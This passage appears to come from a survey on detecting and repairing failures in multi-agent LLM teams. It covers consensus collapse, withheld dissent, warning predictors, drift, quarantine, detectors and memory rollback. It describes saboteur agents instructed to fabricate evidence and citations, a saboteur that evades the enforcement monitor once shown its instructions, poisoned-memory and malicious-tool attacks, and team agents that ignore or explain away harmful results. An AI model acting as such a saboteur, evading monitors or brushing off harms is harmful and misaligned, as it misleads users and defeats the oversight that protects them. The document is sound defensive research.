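Low entropy went with high accuracy across these conditions, so it is a reasonable sign of reliability on average. But the two coordinated agents were hard to detect from entropy because they raised it far less than a single saboteur did, even though they increased the share of hallucinated claims from 1.8% to 9.7%. A defence that gave unreliable agents less influence raised accuracy under this attack to 92.8% but also raised entropy to 0.45, so a team can become more reliable while disagreeing more.

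### Agreement after a single round

Teams can lose nearly all their disagreement in one exchange. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from different providers judged whether programs were correct. They first decided alone, then in each of three further rounds they read one another's verdicts, with short extracts of the reasoning, and decided again. The figures below cover the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round.

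| | First verdicts | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Correct majorities | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The judges became almost unanimous but not noticeably more accurate. Unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22, and by the end every wrong verdict was unanimous. Batra and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in debates among three agents.

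Persuasion explains little of this change. On a slightly smaller set of programs, Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them any other verdicts. Unanimity still rose from 43% to 84%, about four fifths of the rise under full debate. The other verdicts mainly set the direction of the changes. In the debate, 96% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judges had been shown. When Shu replaced the real verdicts with random ones, 90% still moved towards the majority shown.

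As in Batra and colleagues' long debates, the agents' final agreement is weak evidence of who is right, and their first answers are more useful. A second look alone removes most of the disagreement, so an observer has to record the first answers before the agents reconsider them.

Even then, how close the vote was matters more than whether it was split. The majority was wrong on 16 of 176 split votes (9%) and 8 of 115 unanimous ones (7%). Shu points out that two thirds of the initial errors occurred on split votes, but about 60% of all the votes were split. On the full set of 600 programs, the majority was right in 65% of four-to-three votes and 86% of the others.

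An unreadable verdict may be another warning sign. Of the programs that Shu had to drop after the first round of debate because a verdict was unreadable, 31% had started with a four-to-three vote, compared with 4% of those that remained. However, one judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 dropped cases, so the pattern may reflect that model more than judges in general. Dropping these cases also left a set of programs that were easier than average.

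Debate can reduce agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one set of questions and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. A rise in the entropy of the agents' answers after an exchange may therefore be as much of a warning as a fall to zero.

An early split does not show which way the debate will go. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates among three copies of the same model. In 253 of them, a correct majority turned into a wrong one, and 149 of these reversals began in the first round of debate. Adding information from that round raised the AUC of a predictor of such reversals from 0.67 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a debate with such a reversal above one without. But debates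 in which a wrong majority became correct could begin with the same kind of disagreement, and they were more common. Keeping the first vote in every debate would have prevented 251 harmful reversals and lost 804 helpful ones.

### Dissent that agents do not voice

The answers that agents post may also understate how much they disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent for its answer twice, once for the discussion and once in a separate query that they told the agent nobody else would see. They then modelled what happens when an agent's private answer differs from the majority's:

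- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own. It then also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.
- Otherwise it states its own answer. Open disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and the net rate at which this moves them towards the truth is γ.

Suppose a few agents are right and nearly everyone else is wrong. The correct minority grows if open dissent wins over more agents than silence loses, which means (1 − *c*)γ > *ca*. Solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

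*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*).

For example, when γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, *c*\* is about 0.55, so the team can escape a wrong consensus only if agents hide less than about 55% of their dissent.

In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a team's withholding rate rose above its critical value. A monitor could poll the agents privately to look for hidden dissent, but with some models it may find little. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state their own view, the gain from discussion rose for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

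### How failed debates differ from successful ones

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that go with failure in 7,300 runs on eight sets of tasks, including medical questions, finance, ethics and programming. Most teams had three, five or seven agents, running open models from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most of the non-programming tasks, the agents answered alone in the first round, then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and continued until they agreed or reached five rounds.

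Of these runs, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those went beyond the first round. Pitre and colleagues used language models to categorize the errors in these failed runs, and a single run could have several categories of error. They then compared the failed runs with 500 successful ones from the six task sets that did not involve programming.

| Error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
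|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means agents agree before checking the evidence or the dissenting answers. Persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a mistaken reading of the problem after someone has offered a correction or an alternative, was 7.5 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Ordinary mistakes were equally common in both, and 91% of the successful runs contained at least one error. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful runs differ from failed ones in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

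That conclusion is plausible, but the ratios are probably too high. The model that labelled the failed runs had instructions that assumed a failure, while the successful runs were labelled by a different process that hid the outcome. A team that keeps misreading a question will also rarely reach the right answer, so persistent misreading is partly the same thing as failure. Three human annotators examined each of 200 failed runs, and the automatic labels matched their final judgement well, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed categories, but this check did not cover the successful runs.

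The kinds of errors changed once agents had read each other's answers. In the first round, most were individual mistakes in reasoning or framing. New errors peaked in the second round, when problems with consensus became more common, and in later rounds a growing share of errors were failures to recover. Premature consensus also tended to come before other errors. After it appeared, agents ignored tool results 2.8 times as often, and corrections 1.6 times as often, as in debates that had reached the same round without it. Early agreement may not have caused the later errors, since a hard question could lead to both.

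### Wrong majorities and correct minorities

Across the six sets of tasks, about two thirds of the teams' wrong initial majorities were still wrong at the end, and 91% of the correct ones were still correct.

On five of the six sets, between 11% (ethics) and 42% (questions that combine facts from several articles) of the wrong majorities recovered. On the medical questions, 61% did, but that figure is suspicious because the initial majority was right in only 7% of the debates, which is worse than guessing among the options. About half of the medical debates contained an "unknown" answer, so many of the apparent recoveries may be cases where agents had at first given no answer.

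Correct minorities usually lost, and they lost more often in larger teams. The percentages below are shares of all debates.

| Team size | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

A correct minority prevailed about 41% of the time in teams of three and 12% of the time in teams of seven. A lone correct agent faces six others in the larger team rather than two, which may explain much of the decline.

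Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured something similar with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, in debates without a judge that started with a split and at least one correct agent. Teams of three failed to agree unanimously on the right answer in 27% to 52% of debates, and teams of two failed in 55% to 86%. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement, which is better than a false consensus because an observer can see that the question is unresolved.

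Agreement is a much better sign of a correct answer when it exists before the agents communicate. In Pitre and colleagues' runs, teams that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for teams that needed more rounds. Easy questions probably account for much of this gap, but a monitor can still use late agreement to identify debates that deserve more attention.

### Rising confidence in wrong answers

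Agents that report their confidence become surer as a debate goes on, whether or not they are right. In Pitre and colleagues' runs, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose by 10.5 points to 89.3 when the final answer was wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93.1 when it was right.

Subtracting the increases gives starting confidence values of about 79 and 88, so the gap in confidence between wrong and right answers shrank from about 9 points to 4 during the debate. This suggests that confidence, like disagreement, is more informative before the agents influence each other. Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, including when the team ended up wrong.

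The evidence in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* is less consistent. In one analysis, accuracy rises steadily with confidence, from 74% for the least confident answers to 90% for the most confident. In another, which covers all 31,608 answers, accuracy rises from 75% at low confidence to 87% at medium, falls to 76% at high, then rises to 96% at very high. A team that stops debating once its agents sound sure enough would sometimes settle on a shared mistake.

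### Predicting an error one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict problems before they began. They selected 304 debates in pairs, with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. A language model that did not know the outcomes then marked whether and when each of three errors started:

- premature consensus
- failed recovery after disagreement, in which the agents never settle a visible dispute on its merits
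- failed recovery after an unknown answer, in which an agent declines to answer and later either declines again or copies someone else's answer without examining it

After every round, a warning model estimated whether each error would begin in the next round. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used 40 measurements, none of which required reading the messages. Some described how the agents' answers were currently split, using measures such as the majority's share and the answer entropy. Others tracked how many agents had just changed their answers, how often an agent had returned to an earlier answer, and how long the team had been divided. The rest came from the agents' stated confidence.

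The researchers tested the model on each pair of debates after training it on the other 151. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of affected debates in which the alarm came before the error.

| Error | Debates affected | Precision | Recall | Precision of GPT-4.1-mini | Recall of GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 44% | 60% | 69% | 46% | 46% |
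| Failed recovery after disagreement | 45% | 52% | 70% | 46% | 33% |
| Failed recovery after an unknown answer | 31% | 88% | 74% | 72% | 63% |

GPT-4.1-mini, which read the full messages, did worse on every measure. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of the cases of premature consensus, but only 45% of its alarms were correct. Premature consensus occurred in almost exactly that share of debates, so the rule did little more than flag every debate.

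In their introduction, Pitre and colleagues claim very high recall for warnings about persistent wrong framing, premature consensus and oscillating answers. They report results for only one of these errors, premature consensus, and for the two kinds of failed recovery. Recall was between 69% and 74%, so the model missed more than a quarter of the affected debates.

Most of the 40 measurements did little to help predict the first two errors. A simpler model used only the round number, whether the agents disagreed and how many different answers they gave. Its AUC was 0.70 for premature consensus, compared with 0.75 for the full model, and 0.72 for failed recovery after disagreement, compared with 0.78. The third error was easier to predict because it can happen only after an agent declines to answer. A rule that warned whenever an agent declined had a precision of 74% and a recall of 92%, which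 is about as good overall as the full model.

A more basic problem is that these warnings predict a kind of behaviour, not a wrong answer. The three errors were about equally common in the correct and incorrect debates of this test, so even a perfect predictor of premature consensus would have been almost useless for predicting which debates would end in a wrong answer. In the earlier comparison, by contrast, premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failed runs. The results may differ partly because pairing debates on the same question removed differences in difficulty, and partly because the labelling model was no longer told which runs had failed.

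### When most alarms are false

As with the run auditors in the previous section, the precision of a warning depends on how common the error is. Of the 304 debates, 134 had premature consensus. With a recall of 69%, the model caught about 92 of them. Since 60% of its alarms were correct, it must have raised about 154 alarms, 62 of them false. The false alarms came from the 170 debates without premature consensus, so the false-alarm rate was about 36%.

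Now suppose a more reliable team reaches premature consensus in only 10% of its debates. Out of 1,000 debates, 100 are affected, and the model catches 69. It also raises false alarms in 36% of the other 900, or about 325. Only 69 of 394 alarms are then right, about one in six. In general,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of debates affected. The same calculation for all three errors gives:

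| Error | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 10% of debates are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 36% | 60% | 17% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Failed recovery after an unknown answer | 4% | 88% | 65% |

This assumes recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same for the more reliable team, which may not be true. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. Whether a precision of one in six is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Running a program's tests again takes little effort, but stopping the debate or calling in a person every time would soon become impractical.

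### Debates that drift from the question

Agents can agree early and still make their answer worse by continuing to talk. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this problem drift. They had three agents debate for seven turns, mainly with Llama-3.1-70B, and scored the team's solution after every turn. The change in turn *r* is

*F*ᵣ = *M*ᵣ − *M*ᵣ₋₁,

where *M* is the score of the solution, from 0 to 1. A debate drifts when these changes add up to a loss over one or more turns. If the team has the right option after turn 2 and a wrong one after turn 5, for example, the score falls from 1 to 0.

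In 99% of cases, the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of the debate took place after that. On all ten sets of tasks, the solution got worse between the first turn and the end of the debate more often than it got better. On MMLU-Pro, it got worse in 8.7% of debates and better in 4.0%.

Between 7% and 21% of debates drifted at some point on tasks that involved reasoning, knowledge or following instructions, and 75% to 89% did on translation, summarizing and paraphrasing. The higher range probably overstates the problem, because those tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, and the score can fall when an agent merely rewords a good sentence. Only 9% of the drifting translations returned to their earlier score, compared with 45% of the drifting answers to ethical questions.

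Eight people examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates to find out what went wrong. The most common problem, in 60 of them, was a lack of progress, such as agents repeating the same arguments. Poor feedback appeared in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents with nothing left to settle keep proposing small changes, some of which do harm. Repetition after an early agreement may therefore be a warning sign.

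Computing the score *M* requires knowing the right answer, so a live monitor can't use it. Becker and colleagues asked a language model to compare each solution with the next and decide whether the debate was drifting. On MMLU-Pro, this judge caught 57% of the drifting turns and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. These rates imply that about 24 in 1,000 turns were drifting, of which the judge would catch 14 while raising 78 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but a judge that never raised an alarm would have been right about 98% of the time.

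## Isolating a faulty agent and repairing the group's work

After an alarm, the harness or a person can quarantine the suspected agent by fully or partly blocking its messages to the others, replace the agent, correct what it wrote, or restart the work from an earlier point. Quarantine is the most direct response, but it can isolate the wrong agent, and it doesn't undo what the others have already accepted.

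### Quarantine in three stages

Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MedSentry*, tested quarantine in teams of five GPT-4o agents that played medical specialists. The teams answered requests for harmful medical help in innocent-sounding language, such as ways around prescription limits. The researchers replaced one agent at random with a saboteur, which they told to invent citations, fabricate evidence and pretend that other professionals agreed with it. An extra agent, the enforcement agent, then worked in three stages:

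1. **Screening.** It rates every agent on a ten-item scale adapted from psychological tests for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. A score above 60 puts the agent under closer watch but has no other effect.
2. **Confirmation.** It reads the flagged agent's messages for concrete signs of danger, such as made-up data, coercive language or a breach of medical ethics. If it finds none, the agent carries on as before.
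3. **Isolation.** It cuts the agent off in a way that suits the team's structure.

In a layered team, where each layer of agents reads the previous layer's output, the harness removes the faulty agent and puts a harmless placeholder in place of its output. In a team with a leader, the harness drops the agent's messages to the leader but still delivers the leader's instructions. In a decentralized team, the other agents' messages bypass it. In a team that writes to a shared pool, the agent loses write access, and the harness deletes what it wrote earlier.

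A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The table averages the scores for the whole answer and for its first 100 tokens.

| Structure | No saboteur | Saboteur | Saboteur and quarantine | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 76.0 | 69.1 | 74.2 | 74% |
| Leader | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 70% |
| Decentralized | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 67% |
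| Layers | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 35% |

(The paper's text gives 76.0 for the shared pool with quarantine, but its own percentages imply 74.2.)

The saboteur harmed the shared pool most. But in Jia and colleagues' tests, a shared pool protected MetaGPT when a message lost some of its content. Both results make sense because a pool gives every agent a second copy of its contents, whether true or false.

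These losses are small partly because the agents held only one round of discussion. After three rounds, the saboteur lowered the leader-led team's score for the first 100 tokens by about 17%, compared with 6% after one round. Quarantine recovered nearly all of that loss. Monitoring for two or three rounds instead of one made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from acting early.

The questionnaire is the weakest part of the method. It works on an agent whose instructions give it a sinister personality, but an honest agent that misreads a dosage would pass, and a saboteur that knows what the enforcement agent is looking for might pass too. Chen and colleagues tested the second case by showing the saboteur the enforcement agent's instructions. In the leader-led team, quarantine raised the score from 65.4 to 76.3 against an uninformed saboteur, but only from 65.6 to 67.1 against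 the informed one.

The paper reports no false positive rate, so it is unclear how often the enforcement agent isolated a sound member. That rate matters a great deal, for example in a simple vote.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

Suppose five agents vote on a question with two options. Four are each right 80% of the time, independently, and one is always wrong. The majority is right 81.9% of the time, as calculated in the section on voting. Now suppose the harness removes one agent and breaks any tie with a coin flip.

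Removing the faulty agent leaves four sound ones. At least three of them are right with probability 0.819, and they split two to two with probability 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.154. The coin flip settles half of those ties correctly, so accuracy rises to 0.819 + 0.077, or 89.6%.

Removing a sound agent leaves three sound agents and the faulty one. All three sound agents are right with probability 0.512, which gives the correct answer a majority. Exactly two are right with probability 0.384, which produces a tie. Counting half the ties as correct, accuracy falls to 0.512 + 0.192, or 70.4%.

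A correct removal therefore gains 7.7 points and a wrong one loses 11.5. If an accusation is right with probability *q*, removal pays on average only if

7.7*q* > 11.5(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 60%. Picking an agent at random would be right only 20% of the time and would lower accuracy to 74.2%.

This assumes that the team has a faulty member. If all five agents are sound, the vote is right 94.2% of the time, and removing any one of them lowers that to 89.6%.

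### Correct dissenters look like saboteurs

In this example, an agent that disagrees with all the others is usually the faulty one. A lone agent opposes the other four on 43.5% of questions, and in 94% of those cases it is the faulty agent. In the other 6%, it is a sound agent and the only one that is right.

In a three-to-two split, however, accusing one of the two minority agents at random would be right only 36% of the time, far below the 60% needed. In 27% of these splits, both minority agents are sound and correct, and the faulty agent is in the majority.

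Removing a dissenter doesn't change the vote on the current question, because the dissenter was already outvoted. Removal helps or hurts only on later questions, so the harness can wait for more evidence. In the example, the faulty agent is the lone dissenter on 41% of questions, while any particular sound agent is on fewer than 1%, so a second lone dissent by the same agent leaves little doubt that it is faulty.

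Real agents are harder to tell apart because their errors aren't independent. In He and colleagues' debates, where no agent was hostile, the lone dissenter was right about a quarter of the time. An agent may also dissent repeatedly because it has read a document that the others haven't. Its record of disagreement would look much like a saboteur's, but removing the agent would leave the team without access to that evidence.

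### Blocking agents by the credit of their messages

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) scores agents by the quality of their arguments instead of their personality or their place in a vote. Each protected agent has its own detector, a small Qwen2.5-3B model trained on over 100,000 pairs of good and bad messages from simulated attacks. The detector learns to give the good message in each pair a higher score, or credit, than the bad one.

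In every round, a protected agent does the following:

1. It scores each incoming message in light of the question and a summary of the debate so far.
2. It adds the authors of the *k* lowest-scoring messages to its blacklist.
3. It discards all messages from blacklisted agents, in this round and every later one.
4. It writes its own answer from the messages that remain.

Each agent keeps a private blacklist, so an agent that one teammate has blocked can still talk to the others. The team therefore doesn't rely on a single guard that could itself be faulty. Private blacklists also suit teams that no single organization controls, because an agent can always ignore others, even when it can't remove them. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that an organization can act on every agent only if it governs all of them, which is no longer the case once other organizations' agents join.

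Every protected agent uses the same trained model as its detector, so the detectors are less independent than they seem. If that model wrongly flags a correct but unusual argument, every protected agent will probably block the agent that made it.

In the tests, five sound agents running Qwen2.5-72B debated with three adversaries running the larger Qwen3-235B. Without an attack, the teams were right on 97% to 98% of questions. Under the three kinds of attack used to train the detector, accuracy recovered to between 90% and 94% by the third round. Under three other kinds, it reached only 83% to 88%. Feng and Pan describe the second group as stronger attacks, but accuracy may also have been lower because the detector works less well on attacks it wasn't trained on.

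The detector classified 86% to 92% of agents correctly, depending on the test, compared with 68% to 79% for two rival methods. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the sound agents and missed 9% to 14% of the adversaries. These results fall short of the near-perfect detection within two rounds that the abstract reports.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common saboteurs are. At the middle of each range, the false positive rate is 10.5% and the miss rate is 11.5%. In the team of five with one faulty member, the detector would then make an average of 0.885 correct accusations and 4 × 0.105 = 0.42 wrong ones, so about 68% would be right, just above the break-even point. But if only one team in ten has a faulty member, about 15% of all accusations would be right, and most of the harm would fall on teams with no faulty member.

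The actual procedure could do worse than this in a healthy team, because it blocks the *k* lowest-scoring agents in the first round even if no agent has done anything wrong, and it never lets them back. Credit is also recalculated for each message, so a good record doesn't protect an agent that has one bad round. Blocking only agents that score below a set minimum, and letting them earn their way back, would reduce both problems.

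The method lengthened each debate by only about 5%, although the number of messages to score grows with the square of the number of agents.

### Sources and the agents they have misled

Isolating only the attacker's agent may come too late, because a sound agent that has adopted the false claim will keep repeating it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call an agent infected if it isn't under the attacker's control and started with a good answer but later gave a bad one.

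Researchers measured the harm from infected agents by comparing a defence that dealt only with the attackers to one that also dealt with the infected agents. After three rounds, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious output was higher with the attackers-only defence, by 11% under an attack on agents' memories and by 30% under an attack through their tools.

INFA-GUARD replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least suspicious, because an attacker will keep producing false claims however often others correct it. An infected agent can still do good work and may have information the others lack, so the system keeps it and has GPT-4o rewrite its latest reply without the harmful content. All links between agents stay in place, so good information can still reach every agent.

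To tell the groups apart, a neural network takes as input what each agent wrote this round, how that differs from the previous round, and what its neighbours wrote. It estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. The system then checks these estimates against the team's structure. An agent can pick up a false claim only from another agent whose messages it reads, so an infected agent with no suspicious neighbours is an anomaly. If that agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its probability of infection isn't rising, the system clears it. Otherwise, the system adds the agent's most suspicious neighbour to the list.

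The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output after three rounds. G-Safeguard finds attackers in a similar way but cuts their links. Challenger and Inspector are Huang and colleagues' two repairs.

| Agents and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | Challenger | Inspector | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, misleading prompts on common sense | 59.3% | 31.7% | 45.9% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
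| GPT-4o-mini, poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, malicious tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, misleading prompts on common sense | 79.3% | 26.3% | 72.8% | 76.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, poisoned memory | 44.0% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 34.0% | 8.7% |

INFA-GUARD had the lowest share in all of these rows, but not in every test. Against malicious tools with Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe, which restricts what data agents can share, reduced the share to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-GUARD. The percentages for whole teams appear to come from about 60 questions per test, so small differences between them mean little.

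Some of the improvement probably comes from using a stronger model rather than from countering infection. When GPT-4o rewrites a reply, it is also instructed to give the correct answer, so it answers the question for agents that run on GPT-4o-mini. This can't explain the advantage over Inspector, which also used GPT-4o, and it seems less likely to explain the large gains with Qwen3-235B.

Challenger and Inspector did far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' coding teams, where together they recovered nearly all of the lost performance. With Qwen3-235B, they barely helped on common-sense questions, and Challenger made the results worse under the memory attack. A wrong line of code is easier to recognize than a plausible wrong answer to a common-sense question.

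AgentXposed, another rival method, questions agents to uncover hidden intentions, then redirects or expels the suspects. On school mathematics with GPT-4o-mini, 18.0% of agents were wrong with no defence, 26.7% when AgentXposed redirected suspects and 35.7% when it expelled them. Expelling sound agents by mistake would have this effect, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the accusations were false.

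They don't report INFA-GUARD's own false positive rate either, even though part of the system exists to reduce it. Its habit of replacing agents instead of removing them changes what a mistake costs. In the vote among five agents, suppose that the copy always gives the same answer as the agent it came from:

| Response | Accuracy if the accusation is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
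| Remove the accused | 89.6% | 70.4% |
| Replace it with a copy of a sound agent | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Replace it with a copy of the faulty agent | – | 51.2% |

A copy adds no new judgement, so a correct replacement does no better than a correct removal. A wrong replacement does less harm than a wrong removal if the system copies a sound agent, and acting on accusations would then be worthwhile if more than 40% of them were right. But a detector that has just accused the wrong agent may also be wrong about which agent is safest to copy, and copying the saboteur would give the team two saboteurs. When the system picks the agent to copy at random from those it hasn't accused, average accuracy after a wrong accusation is 70.4%, the same as with removal.

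INFA-GUARD used only 7% more input tokens and 9% more output tokens than the agents alone, while Inspector used 227% more input and 75% more output. But INFA-GUARD needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it can't act until the agents have exchanged at least one round of messages.

### Errors that remain in shared memory

Correcting the agents' latest replies leaves older text in place. Suppose a literature agent adds a fictitious clinical trial to a research team's shared notes at step 3. A second agent summarizes the notes at step 5, a third uses the summary to plan an analysis at step 7, and a fourth emails a preliminary result to a client at step 9. At step 10, the harness finds the fault, removes the literature agent and deletes its note. The summary, plan and email still depend on the trial, though they may not mention it by name.

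*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on keeping the parts of an agent system apart. It describes how the threat has moved from bad messages to bad agents and then to bad shared state, and concludes that damage is much harder to undo with shared memory than with a single agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that blocking or deleting one item doesn't prove that its influence is gone, because summaries, search indexes, stored copies, learned routines and permissions may still carry it.

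Undoing the damage, or rollback, requires several things that most teams don't record:

- **The point of entry.** The harness has to know that the fault entered at step 3. If it restores the state from step 4, the false note comes back.
- **A saved state from before that point.** Otherwise there is nothing to return to.
- **A record of what depended on what.** With this record, the harness can redo only the summary, the plan and whatever followed from them. Without it, the harness has to throw away everything after step 2, including sound work by other agents.
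- **A list of actions outside the system.** Restoring an earlier state doesn't recall an email.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing the sources of an agent's information, likewise argues that recovery needs a graph linking evidence, tools, memory and actions. With this graph, the harness can mark a memory as invalid, quarantine the evidence behind it and replay the work from a safe point.

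Summaries make it especially hard to delete everything derived from a bad entry. When an agent condenses twenty notes into one paragraph, the connection between each sentence and its source is usually lost. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that this kind of deletion depends on that connection. A permanent, unalterable record of every entry would preserve the connection, but it would also make true deletion impossible.

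When a restored agent replays its work, it may resend a request because it has no memory of having sent it. If the request was a payment, the client pays twice. The harness therefore has to log completed actions and give the agent the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

There is very little evidence on how well these methods work. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 offered any way to roll back memory, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The resets that Barbi and colleagues tested are a crude form of rollback that avoids the need for tracing by clearing the entire conversation.

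Keeping bad entries out of shared memory is easier than removing them later. Jing and colleagues recommend dividing memory so that each agent can write only to its own part, and labeling every item with its source. A harness could then quarantine one agent's entries without touching the rest. The labels have to remain attached when memory is summarized, which the survey says future benchmarks should test. Xie and colleagues' claim-tracking layer keeps this kind of record for messages, so it might be a starting point.

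### When there is nobody to remove

Quarantining an agent does not help when every agent is sound and the fault lies in how the team divides its work. Srinivasan and colleagues studied such teams, including the one that let sepsis cases go untreated, and tried many ways to bring them back to the standard of a single agent. Their second programming task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting as many views as possible, goals that again conflicted.

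Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. One was to put all nine agents in a group chat. Another was to require approval of each coder's work before it counted as finished, whether from a dedicated reviewer, another coder, or the manager. The experimenters also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it.

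Two other changes did better. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to every coder. In the other, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

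| Change | Sepsis, five models | Sepsis, Mythos Preview | Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | News, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +13 | +54 | −3 | +4 |
| Specification | +15 | +54 | +7 | +5 |
| Safety lead | +26 | +79 | +38 | +2 |
| Specification and safety lead | +32 | +84 | +36 | +9 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24 | +60 | +35 | +12 |

Only the combination of a safety lead and a specification helped consistently. A safety lead alone had no effect on the sepsis task with Opus 4.1 and almost none on the news task on average. A specification alone gave modest gains for most models. On the news task, replacing the team with a single agent still worked best.

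The experimenters had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Agents in teams did all three less often than single agents. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, and 76% of the safety lead's benefit. They accounted for only 6% of the specification's benefit, which suggests the specification made coders more cautious without making them test more. This would explain why the specification and the safety lead work well together.

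The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The failure of peer review is surprising given the Inspector's success in Huang and colleagues' coding teams. The difference is probably where the fault was visible. An Inspector can see a bad line of code in the message that contains it. In the sepsis program, each module may do what the manager asked, and the harm appears only when someone runs the modules together.

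A safety lead also concentrates power in one agent. All the agents in these experiments were cooperative, but earlier experiments with faulty managers and judges suggest that a hostile lead would do more damage than a hostile coder. The higher safety score also came with a larger budget overrun, because catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients.

### Choosing a response

The responses differ mainly in how much the harness has to know before it can use them.

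| Response | What it requires | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming extreme answers | A limit on the number of faulty agents | Very little computation | Errors that most agents share; it also discards correct outliers |
| Resetting the conversation | A sign that the run is failing | All work since the start | Confident errors; a saboteur that is still there afterwards |
| Checking each claim | Trusted facts to compare with | Up to 4.5 times the tokens of self-review | False claims that the trusted facts can't settle |
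| Blocking low-credit agents | A detector trained on past attacks | About 5% more time | 9% to 14% of adversaries, and probably more under new attacks |
| Isolating one agent | The identity of the faulty agent | Its knowledge and its vote | Claims that others have adopted; saboteurs that know the test |
| Replacing sources and correcting the misled | Who is a source and who is misled | 7% to 9% more tokens | Errors that agents held from the start |
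| Rolling back memory | When the fault entered and what depended on it | Repeating the affected work | Actions outside the system |
| Specification and safety lead | A clear statement of what the whole system must achieve | More testing, and often a worse score on competing goals | Harm outside the specification; a faulty lead |

REPA-guided repair, which restores one agent's original instructions, has much the same requirement as isolation, because it also has to identify the source.

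None of these studies compares all the options on the same tasks, so the table can't rank them, but the arithmetic of the vote suggests an order in which to try them. If a suspicion is wrong, checking the claim again wastes a few model calls, and holding back one message until someone has checked it delays the work. Expelling a sound agent, in the example, lowers accuracy by 11.5 points on every later question. A harness with an unreliable detector should therefore act on messages first and expel an agent only after repeated offences, unless the agent could meanwhile do something irreversible. For an agent about to send a payment, a brief suspension is worthwhile even if most alarms are false, provided a person can quickly lift it.
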